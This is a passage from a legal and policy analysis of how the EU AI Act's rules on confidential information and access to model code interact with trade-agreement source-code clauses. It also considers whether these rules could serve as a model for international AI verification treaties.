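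Article 78(5) does not require a company's consent before regulators share its secrets with their foreign counterparts. This makes sharing easier than under the EU's 1991 competition agreement with the United States, where the Commission normally asks companies to waive confidentiality before it shares their documents. A 2013 competition agreement with Switzerland allows exchanges without consent in some cases. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration agreed to share trade secrets from medicine inspections with EU regulators, so such arrangements can work between close partners even for very sensitive material.

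A company that learned of a planned exchange could cite *AKZO Chemie* to argue that the Commission must give it a chance to go to court before sending the documents. But Article 78(5) does not require the Commission to notify the company of an exchange, so this right may be hard to use.

The provision would cover only some of the bodies that test models today. AISI and CAISI may not count as regulatory authorities, because neither has an AI law to enforce. If CAISI did count, its informal reporting to the White House would make it harder for the Commission to conclude that secrets would stay within the centre.

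An international inspectorate would not be an authority of a third country, so the EU would need a treaty to give it access to confidential information. The treaty would bind the EU's institutions and take precedence over the AI Act.

As worded, Article 78(5) also allows the Commission to share underlying material, such as source code, as well as conclusions, such as a warning about a dangerous ability. But the exchange must be "necessary", and sending another regulator a company's code would rarely be necessary when a description of the test and its result would do.

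### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some governments have promised in trade agreements not to demand foreign companies' source code as a condition of entering their markets. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is an influential example. Under the text on the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* page, "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code", or algorithms expressed in the code, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of that software".

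Regulators and courts may still order a company to provide code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but they must protect it against unauthorised disclosure.

The European Union's digital trade agreement with Singapore has a similarly worded ban: "Neither Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, the source code". Its exception is wider. Regulators and bodies that certify products may demand code "either prior to or following import, export, distribution, sale or use" to enforce laws with legitimate policy objectives. An earlier draft, the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2024), includes "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the possible objectives in its footnotes. The agreement took effect in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU-Singapore digital trade agreement enters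 force* (2026).

The difference matters for routine inspections. A regulator that checks every new frontier model before release could rely on the Singapore exception fairly easily. Under the North American text, a company could argue that a general programme of checks is not a "specific" investigation or inspection.

In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) makes a similar criticism of the EU's agreement with India. She argues that its exceptions let Indian regulators see code only after a case has begun, too late to find faults before a system reaches millions of people. She also objects that the EU keeps strong powers at home while limiting India's. Her reading of the exceptions may be too narrow, because they cover inspections and examinations, which regulators often carry out without suspecting anybody. But a company could use uncertainty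 about their scope to delay access.

The European consumer organisation BEUC raised a similar concern in *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), warning that the agreement's source-code clause could hinder enforcement of the AI Act. An Oxford policy brief, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), argues that such clauses make AI regulation harder because some audits and conformity checks need the code. The final Singapore text partly meets this objection by allowing access before sale and extending it to bodies that certify products.

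The clauses can influence domestic laws even without a dispute. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* describes an internal note from April 2021 in which the Commission's trade department asked for the draft AI Act to drop a reference to "full" access to source code and to allow access only for assessing whether a high-risk system complied. Article 92 does not limit access to that purpose.

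Recent American trade agreements do not prevent the AI Office from demanding an American developer's code. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) lists a framework agreement between the EU and the United States, but quotes source-code clauses only from ten other American agreements, with partners including Argentina, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten have an exception for regulators.

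Those ten agreements could still hinder countries that want to copy Article 92. They protect American companies' source code and "other proprietary knowledge", a phrase that could easily include model weights. The exception for specific investigations mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. If Argentina made access to weights a condition for selling a model there, an American developer could argue that the agreement prohibited this and that the exception did not cover weights. Malaysia has somewhat more freedom, because its agreement also allows it to require access to software used in critical infrastructure.

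Governments have not settled how the North American clause applies to AI. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) describes a public dispute in July over whether AI oversight conflicts with the clause, but found no formal proposal on model weights. The United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form that month, which triggered annual reviews, but the agreement's rules remain binding.

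An international inspectorate could not simply rely on these exceptions, because they refer to a regulatory body "of a Party", meaning a signatory country. A treaty on AI inspections would have to state that it prevails over source-code clauses in other agreements between its members.

### The case against the analogy

Uuk reported in November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Christoph sees a modest role for the EU's powers in international cooperation. If enforcement produces useful information in a form that regulators elsewhere can use, they can build on it. He points to the shared methods for evaluating models being developed by an international network that includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Such cooperation is plausible among governments that already trust one another.

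Verifying an agreement between rivals is harder than inspecting companies under the EU AI Act. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to check large-scale AI development and use without leaking companies' or governments' secrets. It identifies more than 20 mechanisms, including sensors that measure what AI chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, but Article 92 gives the Commission no power to interview a company's engineers.

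The AI Office knows which models it can inspect because their providers sell them. Inspectors under a treaty would also have to find undeclared models, and the AI Act does not show how to do that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that some checks would miss large systems that never reach the public, including those for disinformation, cyberattacks or unsafe research. A government that wanted to break the agreement could give inspectors full access to its companies' commercial models and train a forbidden model elsewhere.

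The EU also deals with companies that may hide things from a regulator, whereas under a treaty a company and its government might hide them together. The Commission can fine a company, but an inspectorate could usually only report a government to the treaty's other members, who would then have to decide whether to impose sanctions, perhaps on a country whose technology they depend on.

Secrecy would also be harder to guarantee. If American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's laboratories, each government would expect some of the other's inspectors to work for intelligence services. A duty to report a new job, like the one in the EU's rules, would not deter a spy.

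The EU does not yet have the experience to answer these objections. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no decision requiring access to a model, so nobody knows how well its procedures would protect weights during an evaluation, or whether a frontier developer would comply without going to court first.

These are strong reasons not to treat the AI Act as a model for a whole arms-control treaty. They matter much less for an agreement among friendly governments on commercial models, because they could adopt most of the EU's procedures and share the work of testing. Rival governments would need other methods to find undeclared models and large data centres. Once they found one, their inspectors would still have to agree with the developer on what to examine, who could see it and how to settle disputes over secrecy. The EU has already written detailed rules on all of these.
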